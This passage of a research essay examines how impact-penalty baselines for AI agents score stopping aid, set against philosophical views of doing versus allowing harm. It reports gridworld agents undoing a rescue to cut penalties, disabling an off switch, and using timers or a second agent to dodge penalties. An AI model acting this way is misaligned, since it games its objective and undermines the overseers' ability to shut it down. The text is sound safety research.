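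None of the stories specifies who put the rock there or whose it was. The experiments therefore do not show whether people share McMahan's view that it matters who provided the aid, or Woollard's that it matters whose barrier it is. To find out, researchers would have to vary who placed the rock and who owned it, while keeping John's knowledge and motive the same.

Such an experiment would show which facts influence people's judgments, but not whether those facts should. Colombo (2024) argues that the distinction between doing and allowing is a heuristic that usually helps us make quick moral judgments but can mislead us in unfamiliar, underdescribed or controversial cases. Cases of withdrawn aid are often all three, so if Colombo is right, a majority judgment about withdrawal is less reliable than one about pushing a cart.

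### Losing something or failing to gain it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one plan would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When told instead that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% preferred it. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people mind a loss more than a missed gain, and that the description of an outcome can change which of these it seems to be. Critics of the distinction between doing and allowing harm have suggested that this also explains why doing harm seems worse.

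Kamm answers with a case in which everyone stands to lose. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for anti-venom, because poisonous snakes will reach the town in a few hours and kill anyone without protection. A healthy person is blocking the road, and you will arrive in time only if you run him over. Running him over seems wrong, although the five also stand to lose their lives. This is a good reason to think the distinction between doing and allowing is more than a preference for avoiding losses.

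Kamm adds that describing an act differently does not change whether the agent does or allows harm, because the right baseline is normally what would happen if the agent did not intervene. But for a doctor about to switch off a ventilator she started last week, not intervening could mean either never having started it or leaving it running now.

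## How does a baseline of never having acted score an agent that stops a service?

The initial inaction baseline treats everything the agent has done since the start as one intervention and asks how things would stand without it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, write the baseline state at time t as

s′ₜ = T∅ᵗ(s₀)

Here s₀ is the starting state, T∅ is how the world changes in one time step while the agent does nothing, and the superscript t means that this change is applied t times. If an agent has pumped water out of a cellar for a year, the baseline is the cellar as it would be after a year in which the agent never pumped.

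Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) explain in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that bad outcomes of doing nothing are not side effects of the agent's actions, because the agent does not cause them. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), told a commenter that if nobody ever deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact on the world. This is hard to dispute for an agent that was never deployed, but the baseline gives the same answer for one that kept the person alive for a year and then left.

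### Never switched on, or present and idle

Armstrong and Levinstein make sense of a world where nobody ever turns the AI on by imagining that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The penalty depends on how much the world would probably differ between the signal getting through and the gas blocking it. Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper instead leaves the agent in place and supposes that it takes the no-op at every step.

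The two readings usually agree, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent can influence its surroundings just by being there. Suppose a person pumping out a cellar by hand sees a robot start up, assumes it will take over, and goes home. If the robot then does nothing, the cellar floods, whereas the person would have kept pumping if nobody had switched the robot on.

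Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box, so that nobody outside can see whether it is running and it can influence the world only through its decisions. This might work for a program that sends out advice, but it is unlikely to work for a machine that runs a pump in somebody's cellar. They also admit that if the AI failed to start, people would probably try again, so the world without the AI would soon contain it. The no-op reading avoids this problem, but it needs an action that amounts to doing nothing, and not every environment has one.

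The choice of reading matters most when the agent was already at work at s₀, the moment from which the designers measure impact. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that takes over a moving car from a human driver before s₀. If the baseline is the AI doing nothing from s₀ on, nobody is steering and the car crashes. Under the reading in which the AI never acted, the human would still be driving.

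### How relative reachability counts losses

The 2018 paper paired its baselines with relative reachability, which has the formula

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over all possible states s, and |S| is the number of them. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent could get from state x to state s. It is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never reach s. If the environment is deterministic and the shortest route takes N steps, R is γᵣᴺ, where γᵣ is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γᵣ = 0.99, distant states count as slightly harder to reach than near ones. If γᵣ = 1 (no discounting), R depends only on whether the agent can reach s at all.

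The maximum makes the measure count only losses. If a state is easier to reach than in the baseline, the difference is negative and the maximum replaces it with zero, so gains in some states cannot offset losses in others.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. While both vases are intact, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so the penalty without discounting is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/2. The penalty for breaking both is 3/4. If the second vase would have broken without the agent, and the agent saves it but breaks the first, the penalty is 1/4, because the agent gets no credit for the vase it saved.

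To apply the formula to the cellar, we assume that a flood does permanent damage. There are then two states, dry and flooded. The agent can reach both from a dry cellar, but it cannot get back to dry from a flooded one. If the cellar is flooded and the baseline is dry, the undiscounted penalty is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. If the cellar is dry and the baseline is flooded, the penalty is 0. The cellar example counts the flood as 1 instead of 1/2. The assumption of permanent damage matters because the undiscounted penalty would be 0 for a flood that the agent could pump out without lasting damage.

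### Scoring the five ways of stopping

In the hand pump example, the agent began pumping of its own accord, and the cellar floods when it stops. The baseline replaces everything the agent did from the start with no-ops, including picking up the handle. Nobody pumps in the baseline, so the cellar floods there too. The penalty is therefore 0, and the agent keeps the full 0.2 it gains by stopping.

The floodgate the agent installed and the powered pump it set up get the same score, because neither would have been there without the agent. It makes no difference that the agent has to do something to end these services.

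If the agent had never acted, the floodgate that was there before it arrived would have stayed shut, so the cellar is dry in the baseline. Opening the gate earns the agent a reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 1, for a score of −0.8. Since the formula compares states, the agent receives the penalty again at every later step while the cellar remains flooded. Over ten steps, its total score is 0.2 − 10 = −9.8.

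When the agent took over from a person at the pump, the score depends on when impact measurement started. If it started before the takeover, the takeover doesn't happen in the baseline on either reading. The person keeps pumping there and the cellar stays dry, so the agent's penalty for letting go is 1. Now suppose the designers switched the agent on in the morning, it took over at noon, and they measure impact from one o'clock. On the no-op reading, the baseline begins with the agent at the handle and the person gone. The agent lets go at one o'clock in the baseline, so the cellar floods there too, and the penalty for letting go at two is 0. On the never-switched-on reading, the person would still be pumping at two, so the penalty is 1.

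| What the agent ends | Cellar in the baseline | Penalty for stopping | Total reward when it stops | Penalty per step for continuing, symmetric measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand pumping | Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Floodgate it installed | Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Floodgate it found | Dry | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Pumping it took over after the start | Dry | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Pumping it took over before the start, no-op reading | Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
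| Pumping it took over before the start, never-switched-on reading | Dry | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Its own powered pump | Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |

These scores assume that we know what the person would have done, but in practice the agent would have to estimate it. Naiff and Goel note that when the world involves chance, the baseline state is itself a random variable. If the person would still be pumping with probability p, the expected penalty for letting go is p, and the agent's expected reward at that step is 0.2 − p. An agent looking one step ahead therefore lets go if it thinks there is less than a one-in-five chance that the person would have carried on. If it underestimates how reliable the person was, it could expect almost no penalty for stopping.

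### When the penalty falls on helping

A loss-only measure gives the agent no reason to stop beyond the 0.2 it receives for stopping, but a symmetric measure gives it a much stronger one. While the agent works its own hand pump, the cellar is dry but would be flooded in the baseline, so the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step. If it lets go, the two states match and there is no penalty. At the first step, it receives 0.2 by stopping and −1 by continuing, a difference of 1.2. Each further step of pumping adds another penalty of 1.

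Armstrong and Levinstein's penalties are symmetric. One divides possible worlds into classes using a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest absolute difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any class. If the dryness of the cellar were one of the variables, keeping it dry would count as impact just as much as flooding it.

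Armstrong and Levinstein saw that penalties of this kind could prevent an AI from doing good. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and we want an AI to aim a laser to deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not help, because saving the Earth is a large departure from what would happen without the AI. They propose dividing the job between two AIs. Each calculates one coordinate for the laser, assuming the other AI is switched off. Under that assumption, the laser would miss anyway, so each AI's answer would make little difference.

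The AI in the asteroid case never starts to help, but an agent that has already started can reduce its penalty by undoing what it did, which researchers call offsetting. Suppose the designers give the agent a reward of 5 for installing a floodgate and use a symmetric measure over 20 steps. If the agent installs the gate at the first step and leaves it shut, it scores 5 − 20 = −15. If it opens the gate at the next step, it is penalized for only one step of dryness and scores 5 − 1 + 0.2 = 4.2. If it never installs the gate, it scores 0. Its best plan is therefore to install the gate, collect the reward and then flood the cellar.

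With a loss-only measure, the agent would earn 5 by leaving the gate shut and 5.2 by opening it. It would still open the gate, but only because an open gate is of some use to it in the example.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall off and break. The agent receives a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to take the vase off and then stay put.

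The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues scaled the results so that 1 stands for the best behaviour and 0 for the behaviour they were trying to prevent, and averaged them over 20 runs. The agents never saw this score. For each kind of penalty, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best, so a bad score doesn't just come from an unlucky choice of β.

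An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 with the vase. Adding a penalty meant to prevent damage, using the initial inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, lowered the score to 0. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward of 50, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

This happened even when the measure counted only losses, although a saved vase is a gain. The cause is discounting, which makes a state count as less reachable the more steps it takes to reach. The vase is already broken in the baseline, but an agent that has saved it would need a few steps to reach the broken state, so the measure records a slight loss of reachability. In the two-state cellar, the same effect gives a penalty of (1 − 0.99)/2 = 0.005 per step for keeping the cellar dry. Even a penalty this small can determine what the agent does once it has collected its reward, if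 it gets no further reward for keeping the vase safe.

Without discounting, the loss-only version of relative reachability did not penalize the rescue, and the agent left the vase alone. The symmetric version led the agent to put the vase back with or without discounting. The researchers also tested attainable utility, Turner and colleagues' measure of how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Its usual symmetric form also produced offsetting. A loss-only form avoided offsetting some of the time, probably because the learning had not fully converged.

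Putting the vase back on the belt withdraws completed aid, because once the vase is off the belt, it stays safe without further effort from the agent, like the cellar behind the floodgate. The agent acts like McMahan's rescuer who carries the drowning man back into the water. The baseline scores putting the vase back the same as never having touched it, since the vase ends up broken either way.

Lindner and colleagues trace the problem to how designers write rewards. Designers usually reward the event that marks the task as complete, such as taking the vase off the belt, and not the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as the vase staying intact. Any consequence left out of the reward then counts only as impact. Designers of a service that keeps a cellar dry could easily reward an agent for setting up the pump but not for every hour that the cellar stays dry.

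### Results with the sushi and the box

The starting-state baseline avoided the offsetting that the initial inaction baseline produced with the vase, but it led agents to take the customer's sushi. In the sushi test, the agent received a reward of 50 for reaching its goal. Without a penalty it scored 0.8, since it left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both lowered the score to 0. With either inaction baseline, every measure scored close to 1.

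The researchers also tested a simpler measure, unreachability, which depends only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state. With the starting state as the baseline, it passed the sushi test only because the agent could not restore that state whatever it did. The agent therefore received the maximum penalty in any case, and taking the sushi could not reduce it.

A third gridworld showed this weakness. A box stands in the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes it into a corner where nobody can retrieve it. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting position, so unreachability penalized both equally, and the agent pushed the box into the corner whichever baseline the researchers used. Relative reachability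 and attainable utility penalized the corner more because it puts more states or goals out of reach, so agents using them took the longer route.

| Gridworld and measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, unreachability | Leaves it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes it | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| Vase, discounted unreachability | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |
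| Vase, undiscounted unreachability | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe |
| Vase, discounted relative reachability | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |
| Vase, undiscounted relative reachability, loss-only | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe |
| Vase, undiscounted relative reachability, symmetric | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |
| Vase, attainable utility, loss-only | Keeps it safe | Mixed | Keeps it safe |
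| Vase, attainable utility, symmetric | Keeps it safe | Puts it back | Keeps it safe |
| Box, unreachability | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | Side | Side | Side |

The stepwise baseline, which replaces only the agent's last action with a no-op, did best overall. But undiscounted, loss-only relative reachability also passed all three tests with the initial inaction baseline, which compares the world with one in which the agent never acted. That baseline therefore leads to offsetting only if the measure also penalizes the rescue.

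Counting only losses can also leave an agent free to avoid being switched off. In a fourth gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents with loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility disabled the switch, while those with symmetric versions did not. An agent that avoids being switched off can reach more states than one that sits idle until the episode ends. A loss-only measure does not count this gain, just as it does not count the gain from saving a vase. Choosing between the two kinds of measure is therefore not enough for a designer who wants an agent to be free to help but not to avoid shutdown.

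These experiments date from 2018 and 2019. In 2020, Krakovna and her colleagues tested the same baseline with agents rewarded for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. An agent that computed this reward exactly took the sushi in every episode without a baseline, and in none with a baseline that ran from the start of the episode. When a neural network estimated the reward instead, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. These tests also included a vase, but it only stood in the agent's path, so they did not test whether the agent would have undone a rescue.

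### When undoing is welcome

Some offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The initial inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because the vase would have been safe if the agent had stayed at home. The penalty formula doesn't distinguish between an effect that was only a means, like opening the door, and one that was the goal of the task, like getting the vase off the belt.

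How much time has passed also matters. Naiff and Goel think short-term offsetting is often harmless or useful, but warn that undoing old changes can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. They write that the initial inaction baseline pushes the agent to reverse its actions "with no consideration for the possible harm that reversal may cause".

This is too strong if stopping leaves people worse off than if the agent had never helped. Suppose that after a year of dry floors, the householder moves some irreplaceable papers into the cellar. The agent lets go of its hand pump, and the water destroys them. Without the agent, the cellar would have flooded long ago, but the papers would have stayed upstairs. The flood itself adds no penalty, but a loss-only measure that also tracks the papers penalizes their destruction. If the papers count for 1, the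 agent receives −0.8 for letting go and 0 for continuing, so it has a reason to keep pumping.

A symmetric measure, however, also penalizes the agent by 1 for each step that it keeps the cellar dry. Continuing scores −1 at the next step and stopping scores −0.8, so the papers do not give the agent enough reason to keep pumping.

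## How does a baseline of doing nothing just now score the same stop?

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, designers take the world as the agent's past actions have left it and measure only what its latest action changed. The baseline state is

s′ₜ₊₁ = T∅(sₜ)

where T∅ is again how the world changes in one time step while the agent does nothing. The initial inaction baseline applies this change over and over from the starting state, but the stepwise baseline applies it once, to the state just before the agent's latest action. If an agent has pumped water out of a cellar for a year, the comparison is with a cellar that was dry until a moment ago, when the agent let go of the pump.

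An agent that has just done nothing is already in the baseline state, so its penalty is 0. Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise baseline, count this among its advantages. But the penalty can be above 0 when chance is involved. If rain might flood the cellar whatever the agent does, the real cellar could flood while the one in a separately simulated baseline stays dry. Stuart Armstrong notes in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the penalty then partly measures how random the environment is.

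### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and his colleagues developed the baseline as part of a method called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent its ordinary task reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ is the no-op, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less. Because of the absolute value, the penalty is the same for gaining ability as for losing an equal amount. For a no-op the two terms are identical, so the penalty is 0. This holds even when the outcome is uncertain, because both terms are expected values.

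The size of the Q-values depends on the arbitrary units of the auxiliary goals. To correct for this, the method divides the penalty by SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is how well the agent could pursue all the goals after doing nothing. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

where λ does the same job as β.

The idea is that many goals depend on the same things. An agent that has broken a factory's equipment can no longer achieve most goals that involve the equipment, including the one its designers should have given it. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the right one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said that when he wrote the paper he had no formal explanation of why random goals should work.

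Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds. Three closely resemble the tests with the box (here a crate), the off switch and the vase, except that in the off-switch test the agent is switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. In the fourth, a person walks back and forth in the agent's way, and in the fifth, a pallet is moving toward a person who should receive it. The agent received a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 for the side effect when scoring the results, but not from the reward the agent received. They used 30 random auxiliary goals and a λ of 0.67, and the agent learned over 6,000 episodes how well it could pursue those goals.

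They also changed one feature of the method at a time. The full method uses the stepwise baseline and forecasts delayed effects.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full method | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Without forecasts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| With the initial inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
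| With the starting state as baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| With a loss-only measure | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Replacing the stepwise baseline with the initial inaction baseline changed only the result with the vase. With the new baseline, the agent rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt. This is good evidence that the baseline caused the offsetting, because everything else about the agent stayed the same.

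The method needed few auxiliary goals, and five were enough in the crate test. It was more sensitive to λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the agent's reward is 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli extended the method to large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, using a single random auxiliary goal. With language-model agents, however, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied side effects when evaluating the agents, for example by having a language model imitate the real tools so that risky actions do no damage.

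### Why offsetting no longer pays

The initial inaction baseline can keep penalizing an agent that has rescued a vase for as long as the vase is intact. The stepwise baseline, as Krakovna and colleagues explain, penalizes the agent for each change only once, at the step when it receives the reward for making that change. Once the vase is off the belt, it will stay safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

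The stepwise baseline changes the result for the agent that received a reward of 5 for installing a floodgate and did best by opening it again. With a symmetric measure, installing the gate incurs a penalty of 1, because the cellar would otherwise be flooded. Leaving it shut adds no penalty, so the total is 5 − 1 = 4. Opening it adds another penalty of 1 and a reward of 0.2, so the total is 3.2. The agent therefore does better by leaving the gate shut.

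The agent makes the same choice under a loss-only measure. Installing the gate doesn't lower its score, so it scores 5 if it leaves the gate shut and 5 − 1 + 0.2 = 4.2 if it opens the gate.

### The five stops, scored again

When the agent lets go of its own hand pump, it takes a no-op. The cellar floods both in reality and in the baseline, so the penalty is 0 and the agent keeps the full 0.2. The score would be the same however long the agent had been pumping and however much the householder had come to rely on it.

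Opening a floodgate is an action, and if the agent had done nothing at that step, the gate would have stayed shut and the cellar would be dry, so the penalty is 1 and the agent scores −0.8. The score is the same whether the agent installed the gate or found it there, because the baseline starts with the gate already in place. Switching off the powered pump also scores −0.8, since the pump would otherwise have kept running.

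If the agent took over a hand pump from a person who then left, letting go is again a no-op. The person is already gone in the baseline, so the cellar floods there too and the penalty for stopping is 0.

| What the agent ends | Cellar in the baseline | Penalty for stopping | Total reward when it stops | Penalty per step for continuing, symmetric measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand pumping | Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
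| Floodgate it installed | Dry | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Floodgate it found | Dry | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Pumping it took over | Flooded | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Its own powered pump | Dry | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |

If impact measurement starts before the takeover, the two inaction baselines agree only about the agent's own hand pump and the floodgate it found. Even for that floodgate, the total penalties differ, because the stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the flood once rather than at every later step.

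The score for stopping the powered pump depends on whether the pump would keep running during a no-op, which amounts to switching the agent off for one step. The example assumes that it would. If switching the agent off also cut the pump's electricity, the cellar would flood in the baseline too, and stopping the pump would incur no penalty.

The stepwise baseline also removes the AI's penalty for ruining the householder's papers by letting go of the hand pump. The papers are already in the cellar when the comparison starts, so the water destroys them in both the actual state and the baseline. If the AI switched off a powered pump instead, it would be penalized 1 for the flood and 1 for the papers.

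### A flood that comes three steps later

So far the cellar has flooded immediately. Now suppose the water must first fill a drain, so the cellar floods three steps after the agent opens the floodgate. Just after the gate opens, the cellar is dry in both the actual state and the baseline, so the penalty is 0. By the time the water arrives, the gate has already been open for some time in the baseline too, so the cellar floods in both and the penalty is again 0. The agent therefore keeps its 0.2 even though it flooded the cellar.

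Designers fix this with inaction rollouts. They forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from the actual state onward, do the same from the baseline state, and compare the two forecasts. Here, only the first forecast includes a flood.

There are two ways to make the comparison. Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at a single later time. If that time is at least three steps ahead, the agent pays 1 for opening the gate, but if it is only two steps ahead, the agent pays nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead give each forecast a value that covers all later times:

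RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps into the forecast, starting from k = 0, and γ is a discount factor below 1. For the cellar, V can be 1 when it is dry and 0 when it is flooded. The baseline forecast is dry throughout, so its value is 1. The actual forecast is dry only for k = 0, 1 and 2, so its value is 1 − γ³. The penalty is the difference, γ³, which is about 0.97 when γ = 0.99, so the agent scores about −0.77 for opening the gate.

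Forecasts matter even more when the penalty measures what the agent could do. In an off-switch example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ) for this goal. Doing nothing at the first step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the second. The difference is only 1. If disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown, the difference would be 250 at the γ of 0.996 they used in their experiments. This explains why the agent without forecasts failed the off-switch test.

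When the flood is immediate, forecasts do not change the scores for the five stops. After a no-op, the actual state and the baseline state are the same, so the forecasts from them are also the same. Letting go of a hand pump therefore gets no penalty, however far ahead the designers forecast.

### What each pump stroke costs

With a symmetric measure and no forecasts, each stroke of a hand pump adds 1 to the agent's penalty, because the cellar would have flooded without it, so ten strokes add 10. If the agent set up a powered pump instead, the setup would add 1 and the pump's running would add nothing. The measure therefore gives the agent a reason to prefer devices that run without its help.

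The agent also receives this penalty for working the pump it took over. It now loses 1 at every step for doing the work of the person it replaced, whereas the initial inaction baseline gave no penalty for this.

Forecasts almost remove the penalty for pumping. A stroke delays the flood by only one step, because in the forecast the agent then lets go. If the designers compare the two forecasts at a single later time, both contain a flooded cellar and the penalty is zero. If they use the discounted average, the forecasts differ only at k = 0, so the penalty is 1 − γ, or 0.01 with γ = 0.99. The agent still scores 0.2 by stopping, so under the discounted average stopping beats pumping by 0.21 instead of 1.2.

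### Paying at the takeover

When the agent takes over the hand pump, it sends away the person who would have kept the cellar dry, and the cellar then depends on the agent. Without forecasts, the agent gets no penalty for creating this dependence or for the flood when it lets go. At the takeover, the cellar is dry whether the agent or the person is pumping, and when the agent lets go, the cellar floods in the baseline too.

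When the baseline uses forecasts, the penalty comes when the agent takes over the pumping. If the agent takes the handle and then does nothing, nobody is pumping and the cellar floods, whereas if it never takes the handle, the person keeps pumping. Comparing the forecasts at a single later time gives a penalty of 1, and the discounted average gives 0.99.

But the agent incurs this penalty whether or not it later lets go, so the penalty gives it no reason to keep pumping once it has taken over. Suppose the designers give it a reward of 2 for relieving the person, and use a loss-only measure that compares the forecasts at a single later time. The takeover scores 2 − 1 = 1. The agent's total then stays at 1 if it keeps pumping and rises to 1.2 if it lets go. The penalty might deter an agent from taking over if it had less to gain by doing so.

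Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in their example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. A forecast made when the agent opens the door includes the wind blowing in and breaking the vase, so the agent is penalized then. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default. Closing the door would save the vase but would not cancel the penalty. For this reason they recommend the initial inaction baseline, which does give the agent a reason to close the door.

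Krakovna also describes a version in which an agent drives a car along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car keeps moving at the same speed if the agent does nothing. Further on, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With forecasts, the agent receives the penalty for hitting the pedestrian at the moment it accelerates. When it reaches the light, running the pedestrian over is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Braking would change that outcome, so a symmetric measure would probably penalize it.

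Turner acknowledged this problem on AXRP. An agent might plan from the start to open the door and close it behind itself, so that the vase never breaks. It would still be penalized for opening the door, because the forecast is calculated as if the agent then did nothing, and penalized again for closing it, because that changes the forecast back. These penalties can be large. In the example of the gate with the slow drain, with a symmetric measure and the discounted average, the agent gets a penalty of 0.97 for opening the gate and 0.98 for shutting it one step later, although the cellar never floods.

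Lindner and colleagues trace this to the assumption that the agent can take no further actions in the forecast. In their example, an agent can decide to jump, but the forecast leaves out anything it would do to land safely. A forecast for the cellar also leaves out the agent's intention to keep pumping, so an agent that takes over the pump and keeps it running for years gets the same takeover penalty as one that leaves after a minute.

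### When doing nothing crashes the car

Working a hand pump is one of many tasks in which an agent has to keep acting to prevent harm. Lindner and colleagues discuss another, driving a car on a highway, where the car will probably crash if the agent does nothing. They think this is a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which supposes at every step that an agent already driving the car stops driving. They conclude that researchers must find safe baselines for continuous control before they can use impact penalties for such tasks.

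The crash in the baseline can also hide smaller harms. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because a crash would have spilled it anyway. In the cellar, an agent working the hand pump could drip oil on the householder's papers without penalty, since the flood in the baseline would have ruined them too. A loss-only measure therefore gives the agent no reason to be careful with whatever it is protecting.

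A comment under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* adds that, with forecasts, the agent may also incur repeated penalties for steering. Each turn of the wheel changes what would happen if the agent then did nothing, perhaps by moving the crash from one bend to the next. The initial inaction baseline does not penalize these turns if the car would have stayed in the garage without the agent. A pump stroke incurs a small penalty by comparison because it only delays the same flood.

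Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and his colleagues say it should be a safe policy, under which the agent harms neither itself nor its surroundings. Krakovna and colleagues say it should be what happens by default, safe or not, so that the agent doesn't interfere with events it did not cause. This second view works well for the customer's sushi, which would disappear without the agent's involvement. It is harder to apply to a car the agent is already driving, because the default includes a crash that would happen only because the agent stopped steering.

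A better no-op might help, but designers do not always have one. On AXRP, Turner mentioned an environment shaped like a branching tree, where the agent must always move forward and every move closes off some options. He thought a good no-op should at least keep important options open, but did not think this was the full explanation.

### Agents that change their own baseline

An agent can sometimes lower its penalty by changing what it can do later. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020), Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to restrict its own later choices. He imagines a robot that gets a reward for reaching a blue button and whose only auxiliary goal is to reach a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes eight steps, but it changes how quickly the robot could reach the red button, so the robot incurs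 penalties along the way. A 46-step detour incurs smaller penalties but delays the reward. If the robot can first block itself from moving south for a while, it incurs a single penalty and then takes the direct route without any more, because none of its steps now affects how soon it could reach the red button. The robot was not going to move south anyway, so the restriction changes only its penalty. Armstrong argues that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines create the same incentive. The incentive arises because attainable utility measures what the agent could do. A measure based only on whether the cellar is flooded would not reward this kind of restriction.

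Even with the simple cellar measure, an agent can change what happens when it does nothing. Suppose it fits its powered pump with a timer that cuts the motor unless the agent resets it. Letting the timer run out is a no-op, so the agent scores 0.2 when the pump stops, whereas switching off an ordinary pump scores −0.8. A loss-only measure doesn't penalize the agent for including the timer at the start, even if the measure uses forecasts, because the cellar would have flooded without any pump. An agent that expects to stop one day therefore has a reason to build protection that lapses by itself.

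The agent could also build a second agent to act for it. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* shows that if the first agent then takes only no-ops, its actual state always matches the baseline, so it receives no penalty, whatever the second agent does. In the cellar, the second agent could open the floodgate while the first did nothing. A commenter replied that a forecast made when the first agent builds the second would include the flood, so the penalty would apply then. Armstrong answered that this penalty might still be smaller than the penalty for almost anything else useful the first agent could do, and that the first agent would receive no further penalty afterward.

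## Do the baselines agree with the moral distinction?

To compare penalties with moral verdicts, we can use a simple rule, which is that stopping aid or protection should incur a penalty if it does harm and none if it merely allows harm. This is cruder than the doctrine of doing and allowing, under which allowing harm can still need a justification. But it is good enough to show whether a baseline separates doing harm from allowing it where the doctrine does.

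The table applies the rule to the cellar case. The penalties follow from the two baselines' formulas, assuming a measure that counts only losses, no forecasts, and a comparison that starts before the agent acts.

| What the agent ends | Penalty, initial inaction | Penalty, stepwise inaction | McMahan | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own hand pumping | 0 | 0 | Allowing | Allowing |
| Floodgate it installed and gave away | 0 | 1 | Doing | Doing |
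| Floodgate it found | 1 | 1 | Doing | Doing |
| Pumping it took over | 1 | 0 | Allowing, but the takeover becomes a doing | Allowing |
| Its own powered pump | 0 | 1 | Allowing | Allowing |

Both baselines fit the verdicts when the agent stops working its own hand pump and when it opens a floodgate that it found. In the other three cases the baselines disagree with each other.

The initial inaction baseline gives the wrong result for the floodgate that the agent gave away. The agent incurs no penalty for opening it, although McMahan and Woollard both count this as doing harm.

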